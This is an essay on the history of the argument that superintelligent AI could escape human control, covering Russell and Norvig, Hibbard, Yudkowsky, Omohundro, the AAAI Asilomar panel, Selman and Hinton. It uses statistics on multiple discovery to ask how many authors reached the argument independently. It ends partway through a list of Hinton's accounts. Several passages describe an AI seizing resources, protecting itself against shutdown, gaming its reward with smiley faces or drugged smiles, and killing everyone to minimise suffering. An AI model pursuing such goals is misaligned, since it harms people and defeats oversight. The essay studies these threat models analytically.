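Russell and Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, first published in 1995, is the standard textbook in the field. MIRI's *Russell and Norvig on Friendly AI* (2013) reported that 1,200 universities were using it. In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell recalled that the first edition's final section, "What If We Do Succeed?", pointed to possible good and bad outcomes but reached no firm conclusions. He had adapted the section's title from a scene in David Lodge's novel *Small World*, where someone asks a panel of literary theorists what follows if everyone agrees with them, and none of them has an answer.

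Slides for a later talk, *The Long-Term Future of (Artificial) Intelligence*, contain two passages that probably come from this section. One retells the scene from Lodge and raises the question of why anyone should worry, given that intelligent computers are clearly more useful than unintelligent ones. The other describes the view of futurists such as Edward Fredkin and Moravec that preserving humanity may matter less once it has created a higher intelligence, with the comment "Something to think about, anyway."

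In the chapter "Philosophical Foundations" of the second edition of *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* (2003), Russell and Norvig included extinction in a list of six ethical issues that begins with unemployment and too much or too little leisure. They also wrote that if AI was more likely to do harm than good, researchers would have a moral duty to redirect their work. But they were reassuring about extinction. They argued that humans are aggressive because of natural selection, and that robots designed to adopt their owners' goals would probably serve people rather than conquer them.

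That answer doesn't address the difficulty in premise 2, which is how to give a machine its owner's goals. Russell and Norvig discussed this difficulty in the third edition, in 2010. They gave extinction three and a half pages and each of the other five risks a paragraph or two. The extracts MIRI published describe three ways an AI system could become dangerous.

An AI system could cause a catastrophe without a strange goal or much intelligence if it is wrong about the state of the world. For example, a missile defence system might mistakenly detect an attack and launch a counterattack that kills billions.

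The machine may also have the wrong utility function. Suppose designers tell it to minimise human suffering, added up over time. Even if ten billion people live in near-paradise and each suffers for only one minute a day, the total grows every day. It stops growing only when nobody is left to suffer, so the machine's best plan is to kill everyone as soon as possible. The machine kills people because its goal requires it, so the warning does not depend on premise 3.

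Finally, a system that learns may develop into something its designers didn't intend. Russell and Norvig considered this the most serious case and quoted Good on the intelligence explosion. They argued that a fixed utility function would not solve the problem, because a powerful machine built in 1800 with the morals of the time would now be fighting to bring back slavery. But a machine that can revise its values could read that people think it moral to kill annoying insects, partly because insect brains are primitive, and then apply the same reasoning to human brains.

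By the third edition, Russell and Norvig were citing people connected with the founding organisations. They summarised Yudkowsky's advice, from a 2008 book chapter, to design friendliness into a system from the start, and cited Omohundro for the claim that even a harmless-looking chess program could endanger society. *AGI and Friendly AI in the dominant AI textbook* notes that both names also appear in an earlier chapter of the book. The third edition therefore derived premise 3 from these sources rather than formulating it independently.

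In the same passage, Russell and Norvig write that Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, "once suggested" that a program built to solve the Riemann Hypothesis might take over the Earth's resources to build bigger computers. Yudkowsky used nearly the same example in 2001. Russell and Norvig give no date for Minsky's remark, and when Russell credited him with the idea again in *Defining Intelligence* (2017), the machine was calculating digits of pi. If Minsky made the remark before 2001, he could be a common source for premise 3.

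### How Russell came to worry

Russell grew up with films and stories about machines out of control, but says he was "a pretty straightforward techno-optimist". He wrote a chess program at school in 1975. In the 2017 talk, he recalled that by 1994 he could see that success in AI might cause mass unemployment and that controlling something smarter than oneself was an obvious problem. A gorilla might well regret that its ancestors had produced humans. But he saw that the comparison was imperfect, because gorillas didn't design us, and he did not yet understand why people would fail to control a machine they had designed themselves.

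This recollection is fairly trustworthy because Russell does not claim to have seen the problem in 1995, as he could have done. The passage about Fredkin and Moravec, if it does come from the first edition, fits his account of having noticed a question but not yet finding it urgent.

Russell eventually adopted the explanation that a machine can be extremely good at pursuing a badly stated objective. In an interview with the Carnegie Council, Russell and Woodson (2020) discussed King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold and died of hunger. Russell traces the point to Wiener's 1960 paper, which he says he finds inspiring. His undated slides add premise 3 as a general claim.

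Russell says he decided in 2013 that this was possibly the most important question facing humanity. That year he organised a panel at a major AI conference. His slides, *The Future of AI*, list Anders Sandberg of the Future of Humanity Institute among the speakers and refer to accelerating progress and a race between industrial and military projects. Russell had therefore read the founders' work, was in touch with one of their colleagues, and thought the technology was moving faster. Any of these may have persuaded him, and we can't tell from his case how much each contributed.

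Stating the argument was not enough to get it accepted. The question had been in the field's main textbook since 1995, yet Russell wrote in *Human Compatible* that the people who had begun to doubt the benefits of superhuman AI by 2010 were "mostly outsiders rather than mainstream AI researchers". He also said that his colleagues read Good's passage on the intelligence explosion, found it plausible and then ignored it. Most of the textbook's readers did not start working on the question. Russell himself did so later, and founded a research centre at Berkeley in 2016, as TIME's *Stuart Russell* reports.

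### Hibbard's smiling faces

Bill Hibbard wrote software for visualising weather data at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. In February 2001 he published a column called "Super-Intelligent Machines" in *Computer Graphics*, a professional magazine, and expanded it into a book the following year. He thought that machines would become far more intelligent than people and that the outcome would depend on the machines' values. He expected companies and armies, if left alone, to build machines that served their own interests, so he wanted governments to require machines to have values that served everyone.

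Hibbard proposed that engineers first train fairly simple machines to recognise happiness and unhappiness in human faces, voices and body language, then build the result into more intelligent machines as an innate value. Such a machine would receive a reward whenever people were happy and a penalty whenever they were not. Moravec had imagined household robots that feel "pleasure" on hearing the word "good", and Hibbard wanted to use a similar mechanism to make a superintelligence love humanity.

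Yudkowsky objected, in the 2008 chapter that Russell and Norvig cite, that a machine trained on pictures of smiling people learns some rule that fits those pictures, and that the rule may also fit things nobody would call happy. He illustrated this with a story, possibly a legend, about an army's neural network that was supposed to detect camouflaged tanks. The network did well on the test photographs, but it had learned to recognise the weather, because the photographs with tanks had been taken on cloudy days and the others on sunny days.

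A weak machine with such a rule would merely make mistakes, but a superintelligence could look for the easiest way to satisfy it. Yudkowsky suggested that it might fill the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces. If each face took a million atoms and counted as much as one smiling person, a gram of carbon would yield about 50 million billion faces, scoring roughly six million times as high as eight billion happy people.

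Hibbard replied in 2006, after seeing a draft, that this objection assumed a very poor version of his idea. He argued that by the time anyone can build a superintelligence, it will be possible to build a recogniser more accurate than any human, and that tiny pictures would not fool it.

Hibbard and Yudkowsky were partly talking about different things. Hibbard was right that a superintelligence could tell a person from a picture. But Yudkowsky's machine may know that the faces are not people and produce them anyway, because its reward depends on the rule and not on what the designers meant by it. Hibbard's better recogniser helps only if the engineers build it into the reward itself. This was less clear in the 2001 version, where simple machines do the learning first. Even with a perfect detector of happy expressions, a machine could paralyse people's faces into smiles or keep people permanently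 drugged.

Hibbard later changed the design. In "Model-based Utility Functions" (2012), he proposed that an agent should first work out what is happening in the world and then apply its values to that picture, rather than to its sensor signals. Such an agent gains nothing by feeding itself false signals, because they don't make anyone happier in its picture of the world. Engineers still have to specify what counts as happiness, so the design is better at preventing self-deception than at preventing an agent from treating smiles as happiness.

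In a second paper that year, "Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors", he also dealt with the tendencies Omohundro had described. He suggested an agent that works in two stages and learns about its environment only in the first. The Singularity Institute gave the paper a prize for the best work on the safety of general AI, though he and the institute had disagreed for years. In 2003 he had criticised its guidelines for friendly AI, partly because they neglected politics. He thought safety was impossible without regulation.

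The column appeared four months before *Creating Friendly AI*, so Hibbard can't have taken his argument from that text. But Yudkowsky had been writing about superintelligence online since the 1990s, and we don't know whether Hibbard had read any of it by February 2001. His grade for premise 2 is therefore also unknown, under the rule for unsettled cases. By 2012 he was plainly drawing on Omohundro for premise 3.

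### Which premises the early texts contain

The six texts compare as follows.

| Text | 1. Far beyond human ability | 2. Goals need not match ours | 3. Most goals favour resources and self-protection | 4. Loss of control | 5. Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1991 | yes | partly | no | yes, gradually | no, mostly welcome |
| Weld and Etzioni, 1994 | no | yes, for simple agents | no | no | no |
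| Russell and Norvig, 1995 | yes | unclear | no | raised as a question | raised as a question |
| Warwick, 1997 | yes | partly | no | yes | yes |
| Hibbard, 2001 | yes | yes | no | yes | partly |
| Russell and Norvig, 2010 | yes | yes | yes, citing Omohundro | yes | yes |

The four texts from before 2000 predate the founding organisations, so they are fully independent of them. That independence doesn't extend to older writers. Weld and Etzioni started from Asimov, and Russell and Norvig knew Moravec's work. How much Good or fiction influenced Moravec and Warwick is unknown.

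None of the four contains the whole argument. Weld and Etzioni explained how an obedient machine can do harm but did not consider a powerful one. Moravec and Warwick considered very powerful machines and predicted the machines' goals by analogy, Moravec with children and Warwick with farm animals. Someone who had read all four by 1997 could have combined Weld and Etzioni's literal-minded softbot with Moravec's superhuman robots and arrived at something close to Yudkowsky's position, but would still have needed a reason to expect the softbot to resist being switched off. In Asimov's Third Law, self-protection is something engineers install on purpose. Apart from Minsky's undated remark, nothing in these researchers' early work suggests that an ordinary goal might lead a machine to protect itself.

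## What the number of independent formulations can show

Readers can't infer anything from the repetition of the AI risk argument without knowing how many people made it independently. The table lists the authors by date and shows which of the five premises each one used. In the last column, "full" means that the text was written before the founding organisations could have influenced it.

| Author | 1. Far beyond human ability | 2. Goals need not match ours | 3. Most goals favour resources and self-protection | 4. Loss of control | 5. Catastrophe | Independence from the founding organisations, and any earlier source |
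|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wiener, 1960 | partly | yes | no | yes | yes | full |
| Good, 1965 | yes | hinted | no | as a proviso | no | full |
| De Garis, 1990 | yes | yes | partly | yes | yes | full; common source (Good) for premise 1 |
| Moravec, 1991 | yes | partly | no | yes, gradually | no | full; earlier sources unknown |
| Vinge, 1993 | yes | partly | no | yes | yes | full; quotes Good for premise 1 |
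| Weld and Etzioni, 1994 | no | yes | no | no | no | full; starts from Asimov |
| Russell and Norvig, 1995 | yes | unclear | no | as a question | as a question | full; knew Moravec's work |
| Warwick, 1997 | yes | partly | no | yes | yes | full; earlier sources unknown |
| Hibbard, 2001 | yes | yes | no | yes | partly | unknown for premise 2 |
| Yudkowsky, 2001 | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | founder |
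| Bostrom, 2003 | yes | yes | partly | yes | yes | founder; cites Yudkowsky |
| Omohundro, 2007 | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | unknown for premise 3; common source (Good) for premise 1 |
| Russell and Norvig, 2010 | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | derivation for premise 3 |

### A strict count and a loose one

On a strict standard, two authors make the same argument only if they share all five premises, with premise 3 as a general claim about goals. Three texts in the table meet this standard: Yudkowsky's, Omohundro's and the 2010 textbook by Russell and Norvig. The textbook doesn't count as independent because it took premise 3 from others, and Bostrom's 2012 paper is also excluded. That leaves Yudkowsky and Omohundro, whose grade is unknown. Omohundro is therefore the only outsider who may have reached the whole argument independently, and this is not certain.

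Marvin Minsky's undated remark about the Riemann Hypothesis could raise or lower this count. He may be a second outsider who reached the argument independently, or the other two may both have drawn on him.

De Garis's 1990 paper also qualifies if a partial version of premise 3 is enough, but counting it means treating his appeal to natural selection and Omohundro's appeal to planning as the same premise.

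Seven texts meet a loose standard that requires only premises 1, 4 and 5: people build machines far more capable than themselves, lose control of them and suffer a catastrophe. Excluding Bostrom, who cites Yudkowsky, and the 2010 textbook, which cites people connected with the founding organisations, leaves five authors: de Garis, Vinge, Warwick, Yudkowsky and Omohundro. All of them except Warwick drew to some extent on Good for premise 1, so that premise may have been discovered independently only twice, by Good and by Warwick, and perhaps only once.

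Loosening the standard also lets in much older texts. Lukeprog's timeline, *AI Risk & Opportunity*, includes Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1921), in which robots kill every human but one, and a 1951 lecture in which Alan Turing said that "we should have to expect the machines to take control". *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of the field, describes the alignment problem as a refinement of an old fear that our creations will turn against us, and mentions *Frankenstein*, Butler and Asimov. Nearly everyone who grew up in the twentieth century met that fear in some story, so a looser standard adds authors but makes it almost impossible to rule out a common source.

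The same problem affects premise 2. A comment below *AI Risk & Opportunity* quotes a 1974 article by Versenyi, who argued that people could make a robot perfectly safe only if they knew all their own purposes in every future situation. Twenty years later, Weld and Etzioni ran into a small version of this difficulty when they tried to define harm. But Versenyi was discussing Asimov's laws and Wiener, and Weld and Etzioni took their title from Asimov, so both may have noticed the same gap in the First Law.

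### What one more author adds

Merton thought that scientists who make the same discovery while working far apart are "responding to much the same social and intellectual forces". *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (2026) presents a recent version of this view, in which the ideas and tools of a period lead very different minds to the same result. A calculation with invented numbers shows how far a count of authors can support this view.

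Suppose two hypotheses are equally likely at first: either conditions had made the AI risk argument easy for an informed researcher to reach, or it still took unusual insight. Suppose also that a researcher who has not come across the argument has a 30 per cent chance of stating it if it is easy to reach and a 10 per cent chance if it is not. Each independent formulation then multiplies the odds that the argument was easy to reach by 0.30 / 0.10, or 3.

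| Evidence | Odds that the argument was easy to reach | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| No formulation considered | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| One independent formulation | 3 to 1 | 75% |
| Two independent formulations | 9 to 1 | 90% |
| One independent and one derived | 3 to 1 | 75% |
| One independent and one of unknown grade | 4 to 1 | 80% |

The derived formulation, like any number of others, adds no evidence about how easy the argument was to come up with, because a person who has read an argument is about as likely to repeat it whether it was easy or hard to think of.

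The last row represents Yudkowsky and Omohundro. Suppose there is an even chance that Omohundro had already met the argument, and that someone who has met it has a 50 per cent chance of stating it. He then states it with probability 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.40 if the argument is easy to reach, and 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.30 if it is not. His talk therefore multiplies the odds that the argument is easy to reach by only 4/3. The exact figure depends on the assumed probabilities, but a statement from an author who may have heard the argument is always weaker evidence than one from an author who had not.

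Even if two formulations were fully independent, we would not know from that alone which conditions mattered. Looking for traces of a condition in the arguments themselves can help. *AI Risk & Opportunity* reports that in 1966 the novelist Dennis Feltham Jones and a writer named Cade both argued that national rivalry would push governments to build superintelligent machines, which would end up ruling the planet. It is unknown whether either had seen the other's work. The Cold War is an obvious candidate for a shared condition, because both arguments depend on great powers being afraid to fall behind.

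Premise 3 has no such connection with the years around 2000. Omohundro used economics from 1944, and Yudkowsky used little more than the idea of a means to an end. Neither needed any fact about computers that Good did not know in 1965. Cheaper computing may have led both men to take up the subject, but it cannot explain why they reasoned as they did.

### Ideas that nobody finds

Lists of multiples seem to show that discoveries are inevitable, but chance alone would also produce such lists. Imagine a thousand researchers, each of whom picks one of a thousand undiscovered ideas at random and finds it. The average is one discoverer per idea, but some ideas attract several researchers and others attract none. The Poisson distribution describes the result:

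P(k) = e^(−λ) × λ^k / k!

Here *k* is the number of people who find an idea and λ is the average number per idea. If λ = 1, then out of 1,000 ideas, about 368 have no discoverer, 368 have one, and 264 have two or more. A historian who looked only at the 632 ideas that somebody found would see that about 42 per cent were multiples. The historian might conclude that someone was bound to make every discovery, even though nobody found the other 368 ideas.

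Derek de Solla Price, a historian of science, suggested this model. In *Abstracts 1-199*, a list of summaries of his own papers, Simonton reports that it predicts almost all the variation in Merton's list and in Ogburn and Thomas's. He concluded in 1978 that progress in science and technology is largely indeterminate, and that luck matters so much that the theory of great geniuses and the theory of social forces fail equally. A year later he tested both theories against chance, using 579 multiples and 789 scientists and inventors, and found that chance did best, followed by social forces.

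The 37 per cent comes from the model, because nobody can count undiscovered ideas. Several models can fit the known multiples equally well but give different estimates of how many ideas people miss. The calculation shows that multiples don't prove inevitability, but it can't show that discoveries are mostly luck.

It also shows how little we can learn about one idea from a count of two. If the average number of discoverers is one, the chance of exactly two is 18 per cent. If the average is three, it is 22 per cent. But the chance that nobody finds the idea is 37 per cent in the first case and only 5 per cent in the second. Two independent formulations of the AI risk argument would fit either case almost equally well.

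Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, reject the Poisson model but defend inevitability. They counted influential papers as multiples when those papers had displaced the same earlier paper, meaning that later authors cited the new paper instead of the old one. In these data and three other collections, the number of discoverers per idea had a much longer tail than a Poisson distribution, with a few ideas having very many discoverers.

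A longer tail doesn't make a typical idea more likely to be found. Suppose half of all ideas have no discoverer, a quarter have one, an eighth have two, and so on. The average is still one, and about 3 per cent of ideas have five or more discoverers, compared with 0.4 per cent under the Poisson model. But the share that nobody finds rises from 37 to 50 per cent, because more of the researchers find the same popular ideas.

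The method is also a poor test of independence, since papers that displace the same predecessor have a common source by definition. The index it relies on has another fault, which Kim, Kojaku and Ahn (2025) describe in *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness*. When two papers report the same breakthrough and one cites the other, that single citation can move a paper from the top of the scale to the bottom. The index can therefore miss the simultaneous discoveries that a study of multiples needs to find.

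Li and colleagues concede that funding and collaboration affect how and when breakthroughs happen. The value of a warning depends mostly on when it comes. Even if somebody was bound to state the AI risk argument eventually, it would have been useless as a warning if it came only after people had built the machines.

### How often people rediscover things

Researchers can measure across a whole field how often two teams do the same work, instead of collecting famous cases. Hagstrom surveyed American scientists in 1966 and published the results in *Competition in Science* (1974). More than 60 per cent said that someone else had published their discovery first at least once in their careers. But a career contains many projects, and only 1.2 per cent said it had already happened to their current one, as Clancy notes. If they were halfway through on average, the risk for a whole project was around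 2.5 per cent. A scientist who completed forty projects at that risk would have a 64 per cent chance of being beaten to publication at least once.

Structural biologists, who work out the shapes of proteins, provide better data because they deposit each result in a shared database before it appears in print. In *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, Hill and Stein (2025) found 1,611 races among the projects deposited from 1999 to 2017, involving about 5 per cent of all projects. The chance of losing a race between submission and publication was about 3 per cent, but the 822 biologists they surveyed guessed 27 per cent. This weakens Merton's argument from scientists' worries about priority, since scientists may overestimate the risk about ninefold.

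Estimates from other fields span a wider range. In evolutionary medicine, *Quantifying simultaneous innovations in evolutionary medicine* looked for papers that introduced the same new technical term in the same year. It found no significant geographical clustering among their authors, which suggests that the shared terms didn't simply come from contact between neighbours. Clancy calculates from the same research that 5.6 per cent of lasting new terms had more than one introducer, though he thinks 2 to 3 per cent is more accurate because some authors published the same term twice. For American patents, he calculates a rate of about 0.02 per cent.

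Clancy then asks what would happen if the first discoverer gave up. If the chance of rediscovery is *p* each year, the chance that nobody makes the discovery in twenty years is (1 − p)^20. The last column below shows the same calculation for the six years between Yudkowsky's 2001 text and Omohundro's first talk.

| Yearly chance of rediscovery | Nobody within 20 years | Somebody within 6 years |
|---|---|---|
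| 0.1% | 98% | 1% |
| 2% | 67% | 11% |
| 3% | 54% | 17% |
| 10% | 12% | 47% |

At ordinary rates, an abandoned idea is more likely than not to go twenty years without being rediscovered. Clancy suggests a rate of 10 per cent for ideas that everyone can see will be important, which makes rediscovery within twenty years very likely. If Omohundro did reach premise 3 without help, the AI risk argument looks more like one of these ideas.

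Wars give some idea of what happens when scientists can't read one another's work. Clancy reports that after 1914 the share of citations going to papers from the enemy side fell by 85 per cent, and the titles of the two sides' papers grew less alike each year. If conditions had been driving everyone towards the same discoveries, the two sides' work should have stayed more alike. During the Cold War, the American mathematician Persi Diaconis was stuck on a problem for twenty years and asked everyone in the United States who might be able to help, but Soviet mathematicians had already done a lot of work on such problems.

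These rates transfer poorly to warnings. A protein has one shape, so anyone can tell when two teams have solved the same problem, but the number of people who made the AI risk argument depends on how similar two versions must be to count as the same argument. The biologists were also competing for jobs and citations, and Hill and Stein argue in *Race to the Bottom* that the projects with the most scientific potential attract the most competitors. Before 2000, people who warned about superintelligent machines could expect hardly any reward and ran some risk of ridicule. Clancy thinks rediscovery is least certain for ideas that turn out to be important but didn't look important beforehand, because few people try to find them.

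Other differences work in the opposite direction. Scientists stop working on a problem once somebody publishes the answer, but *Creating Friendly AI* can't have discouraged many AI researchers from thinking of the argument again, because hardly any had heard of it. Thinking of a warning also doesn't require a laboratory. And people who accept a warning have a reason to repeat it, while a biologist gains little by announcing a known protein. We should therefore expect many more repetitions of a warning than of a scientific result, so the number of people who give a warning is a poor guide to the number who thought of it themselves.

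### Looking for precursors

Historians usually look for the precursors of an idea only after it has become famous. The MIT Press Reader's *Is Discovery Inevitable or Serendipitous?* describes how people trace the coincidences that led to a discovery and conclude that it must have been "in the air". They have no reason to look for the similar coincidences they could find behind many ideas that came to nothing.

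One reader of lukeprog's timeline complained that it was a "cherry picked set" that left out all the people who doubted the danger. Lukeprog asked who had criticised the idea before 1993, and the reader asked in return who had criticised God before theists started promoting the notion. This is a good answer because people rarely publish objections to an idea that nobody is promoting. A search of the early literature will therefore find the few who warned of the danger and miss everyone who briefly considered it and saw no problem.

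The calculation about Yudkowsky and Omohundro also left out those people. If a researcher has a 30 per cent chance of stating the argument when it is easy to reach and a 10 per cent chance when it isn't, the chances of silence are 70 and 90 per cent. Each silent researcher therefore multiplies the odds that the argument is easy to reach by 7/9, and nine of them bring odds of 9 to 1 down to slightly worse than even. With more realistic chances of 0.3 and 0.1 per cent, the same drop takes about 1,100 silent researchers, which is still not many for a field whose main textbook was in use at 1,200 universities.

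Hindsight also affects how historians read the texts. In Jack Williamson's 1947 story *With Folded Hands*, robots ordered to guard people from harm lobotomise those who resist. *AI Risk & Opportunity* describes this as an example of "perverse instantiation", and it finds a "treacherous turn" in Thomas Ryan's 1977 novel. Both terms come from a book Bostrom had not yet published. The resemblances are real, but a reader who didn't already know Bostrom's argument might have taken the first story for a satire on overprotective government and the second for a thriller about hackers.

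A fairer test would choose the sample before looking for the argument. A historian could take every AI textbook published between 1960 and 2000, or every presidential address to the main AI societies, and count how many contain each premise. The sample would include authors who stated none of the premises, and the count could show whether the share of texts containing each premise rose as computers improved.

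### Decades of scattered statements

If a change in conditions had suddenly made the argument easy to reach, its formulations should have bunched together soon afterwards. The eight entries in lukeprog's timeline from 1959 to 1993 are between three and seven years apart, and they did not become more frequent as computers became more powerful. At Moravec's rate of a thousandfold every twenty years, machine calculation improved more than a hundred-thousandfold over that period. The timeline lists only ideas that lukeprog considered new, so it doesn't show how many people repeated the old ones.

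*Re-inventing Willis* traces a similar case in mathematics, the branching process, which models a population whose members each leave a random number of offspring. Bienaymé and Cournot described it in the 1840s, Galton and Watson in the 1870s and Fisher in 1922, and at least four more groups found it between 1929 and 1944. The paper counts a rediscovery only when people found the same thing in the same way. By the 1920s, people had been able to find the model for eighty years, so no single change in that decade made it possible. More people apparently had a use for it by then, so they found it more often.

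The AI risk argument may have followed the same pattern. The comparison table contains two texts from before 1990 and nine from 1990 to 2003, and lukeprog writes that interest and new ideas grew rapidly after 1993. Some of that growth happened on the Extropians list, where people could read one another's ideas. The rest could be due to better computers, or to the choice to include academics from those years in this comparison. Premise 3 best fits an explosion of interest, because the two people who stated it as a general claim did so only six years apart, but they may have been in contact.

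By 1965 Wiener and Good had published most of what the later authors needed. Others took up the argument only much later, which suggests that for decades people could have made it but had little reason to. Changed conditions may have given them a reason, which is a weaker claim than saying those conditions made the argument possible.

### Easy to reach, or sound

Agreement supports a conclusion only if people are more likely to reach it when it is true than when it is false. People who point to convergence often want it to show that the danger is real as well as that the argument was easy to reach, but an argument can be easy to reach and wrong. For example, many people independently conclude that a coin that has come up heads five times in a row is due to come up tails, because they share a human tendency to make this mistake.

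The two uses of convergence also need different kinds of independence. Showing that an argument was easy to reach requires authors who thought of it without hearing it from someone else, while showing that it is sound requires separate lines of reasoning, even if one author had heard the other's conclusion. Suppose Yudkowsky told Omohundro in 2006 that machines will tend to protect themselves, and Omohundro then derived this himself from the economics of rational choice. Omohundro's derivation would add nothing to the evidence that the idea was easy to think of. But it would still be some evidence that the idea is correct, because a mistake in Yudkowsky's reasoning need not affect Omohundro's.

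*Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics* (2014) quotes a reviewer who defined convergence as "the intersection of research trajectories that have different initial directions". There is some convergence of this kind on Premise 3. Yudkowsky reached it starting from goals and subgoals, and Omohundro starting from faulty software and expected utility. De Garis started from evolving neural networks and reached part of it.

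How strongly this agreement supports the argument depends on the assumptions the three derivations share. Yudkowsky and Omohundro both assumed a machine that pursues a lasting goal and plans in the real world. If advanced machines turn out to be different, both derivations fail, however many other authors made the same assumption. De Garis instead assumed machines that reproduce and change themselves at random. The two mechanisms thus apply to different kinds of machine, so a reader who doubts that either kind will exist has little reason to find the three authors' agreement persuasive.

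## Changed conditions and the minds of AI researchers

The whole argument was in print by 2001, but most AI researchers ignored it for years afterwards. According to step (d), they eventually changed their minds more because conditions changed than because people promoted the argument. If so, researchers' views should have changed when the technology advanced, and the views of those with the most reason to be surprised should have changed the most.

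A researcher's estimate of the risk by a given year has roughly two factors:

P(catastrophe) = P(powerful AI by then) × P(catastrophe, given powerful AI)

Suppose a researcher thinks powerful AI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving within thirty years and, if it arrives, a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. She therefore puts the overall risk at 1 per cent. If seeing a new system leads her to raise the chance of arrival to 60 per cent, her estimate of the risk rises to 6 per cent, although she hasn't changed her mind about how such a machine would behave. The chance of arrival depends on premise 1, and the chance of catastrophe after arrival depends on premises 2 to 5.

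Four conditions could have mattered, and each predicts something different.

| Condition | When it changed | Who should change their minds |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Steadily, for decades | People who think hardware is the main obstacle, and only gradually |
| Working perception | From about 2012 | People in vision and robotics, and those whose planning programs needed eyes and ears |
| General language ability | From about 2020 | People who thought that understanding language was a distant goal |
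| Commercial investment | From about 2013 | Outsiders first, because people who earn their living from AI have a motive to doubt its dangers |

All four bear mainly on the first factor, since none is direct evidence about what goals a machine would have. Someone who had always expected computers to keep improving at the usual rate would have no reason to change their estimate when that happened.

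### The panel at Asilomar

In 2008 Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher and president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), commissioned a study of the long-term future of AI. He told The New York Times that the field would have to "make some sort of statement" sooner or later, given "the rising voice of the technorati" and of people worried about intelligent machines. The article, *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man* (2009), mentions Vinge, the computer entrepreneur Bill Joy and the inventor Ray Kurzweil. So the association took up the question because outsiders were talking about it.

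AAAI lists 25 members, including Horvitz and his co-chair, Bart Selman of Cornell University. The others included Sebastian Thrun, who had led the team behind a prize-winning driverless car; the machine-learning researchers Tom Mitchell and Andrew Ng; and Oren Etzioni, who had helped to raise the problem of harmful softbots in 1994. The members split into three subgroups, chaired by David McAllester (pace, concerns, control and guidelines), Milind Tambe (the nature and timing of disruptive advances) and David Waltz (ethical and legal challenges). After months of discussion by email and telephone, the group met at Asilomar, on the Californian coast, on 21 and 22 February 2009.

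That August, Horvitz and Selman's *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009) reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion and about large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems. McAllester's subgroup suggested telling the public that such outcomes were unlikely and turning attention to "actionable, shorter-term challenges". The second subgroup's examples included privacy, systems that can explain their reasoning, and malicious software that studies its victims. The third discussed who should pay when an autonomous system makes a costly mistake, and how people might react to machines that imitate feelings. Panel members still wanted more research on verifying how complex systems behave, and some wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion".

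Horvitz and Selman had chosen Asilomar partly because biologists met there in 1975 to discuss the dangers of splicing genes, but they thought AI was a less urgent concern. The biologists had faced a sudden advance, whereas AI had made "relatively graceful, ongoing progress", at a pace that AI scientists found somewhat disappointing. This is useful evidence for step (d) because they wrote it at the time. People who see no urgency because progress is slow ought to reconsider when it speeds up.

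It is less clear which argument the panel had doubted. AAAI's description of the study names Good, Vinge and Asimov, but neither it nor the interim report mentions Omohundro, Yudkowsky or Bostrom, or the idea that most goals would give a machine a reason to protect itself. The panel plainly considered premises 1 and 4, but it may never have discussed premise 3, even though Omohundro's paper had come out the year before.

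The members also didn't all agree. *The Singularity*, a July 2009 blog post by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow, describes a conversation with McAllester, who expected an "AI chain reaction" in which a computer repeatedly improves itself. He thought that machines might outthink people within a couple of decades and certainly would eventually. McAllester, who chaired the subgroup on loss of control, was thus among the least sceptical people on the panel. Mitchell told the Times that he had arrived thinking Joy's and Kurzweil's predictions were far off, and that the meeting made him want to be more outspoken, particularly about the collection of personal data.

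### Selman's explanation

Selman later described what had changed in his slides, *Intelligence Explosion*. The slides are undated, but the programme in the Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) dates the talk to 4 January 2015. He recalled that the panel had seen "no high urgency for immediate action" and had found the warnings from outside AI too alarmist. Five years later, he said, sentiment had changed among "a good fraction of AI researchers".

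His main reason was that machine perception was "starting to work (finally!)" after more than fifty years. Researchers had built programs for planning, reasoning and search, assuming that something else would supply a description of the world, but nothing could. Even Thrun's car of 2005 drove "blind". Once systems could recognise what was in front of them, all those older methods became useful together.

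Selman also mentioned computing power, data and commercial interest "at a scale never seen before in our field". The core ideas of neural networks dated from the mid-1980s but needed several orders of magnitude more computing power and data to succeed. He took their success as support for Moravec's view that hardware was the obstacle. He added that researchers hadn't predicted the advance and that many had given up on neural networks. This supports his explanation if surprise is what changes minds.

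But Selman was describing other people's views as well as his own, and he seems to have overestimated how much theirs had changed. A summary of his research project in *AI Researcher Bart Selman* (Kumar, 2016) refers to a "general consensus" that progress was accelerating and to a belief that human-level AI would arrive within one or two decades. The combined forecast of researchers surveyed in 2016 gave it a 50% chance of arriving only by 2061. Selman was also speaking at a meeting of people already interested in the subject, half a year after Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out, so the change he noticed had at least one other possible cause.

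His colleagues from the panel had changed their views less. Horvitz (2014), in *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, treated loss of control as a question for research. He asked whether such outcomes were possible at all, and thought studies might calm people by showing they were not. Tom Dietterich, also on the panel, wrote in *How To Create an Intelligence Explosion* (2015) that comparing AI to a nuclear chain reaction was "not an accurate depiction of the risks".

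Selman still listed language as an unknown. His example was a sentence about a large ball that crashed right through a table because it was made of Styrofoam. A reader has to know that Styrofoam is weak to see that "it" means the table, and nobody in 2015 knew how to give a machine such common sense.

### Hinton and Bengio

In May 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies modern AI, announced that he was leaving Google. One reason he gave was his age, 75. The other, Brown reported for MIT's business school, was that he had changed his mind about the relationship between humans and digital intelligence.

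Hinton had met the argument before. "The Doomsday Invention", the *New Yorker*'s 2015 profile of Bostrom, describes the two men talking at a meeting in London. Hinton placed himself "in the camp that is hopeless", partly because he expected governments to use AI to terrorise people. He also remarked that less intelligent things don't have a good record of controlling more intelligent ones. He therefore already accepted something close to premise 4, but he didn't expect human-level AI before 2070 and thought there was plenty of time.

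Hinton's accounts of what moved him vary:

- He told Lazarus of the *Spectator* that a Google language model called PaLM could explain why a joke was funny, and "that shocked me".
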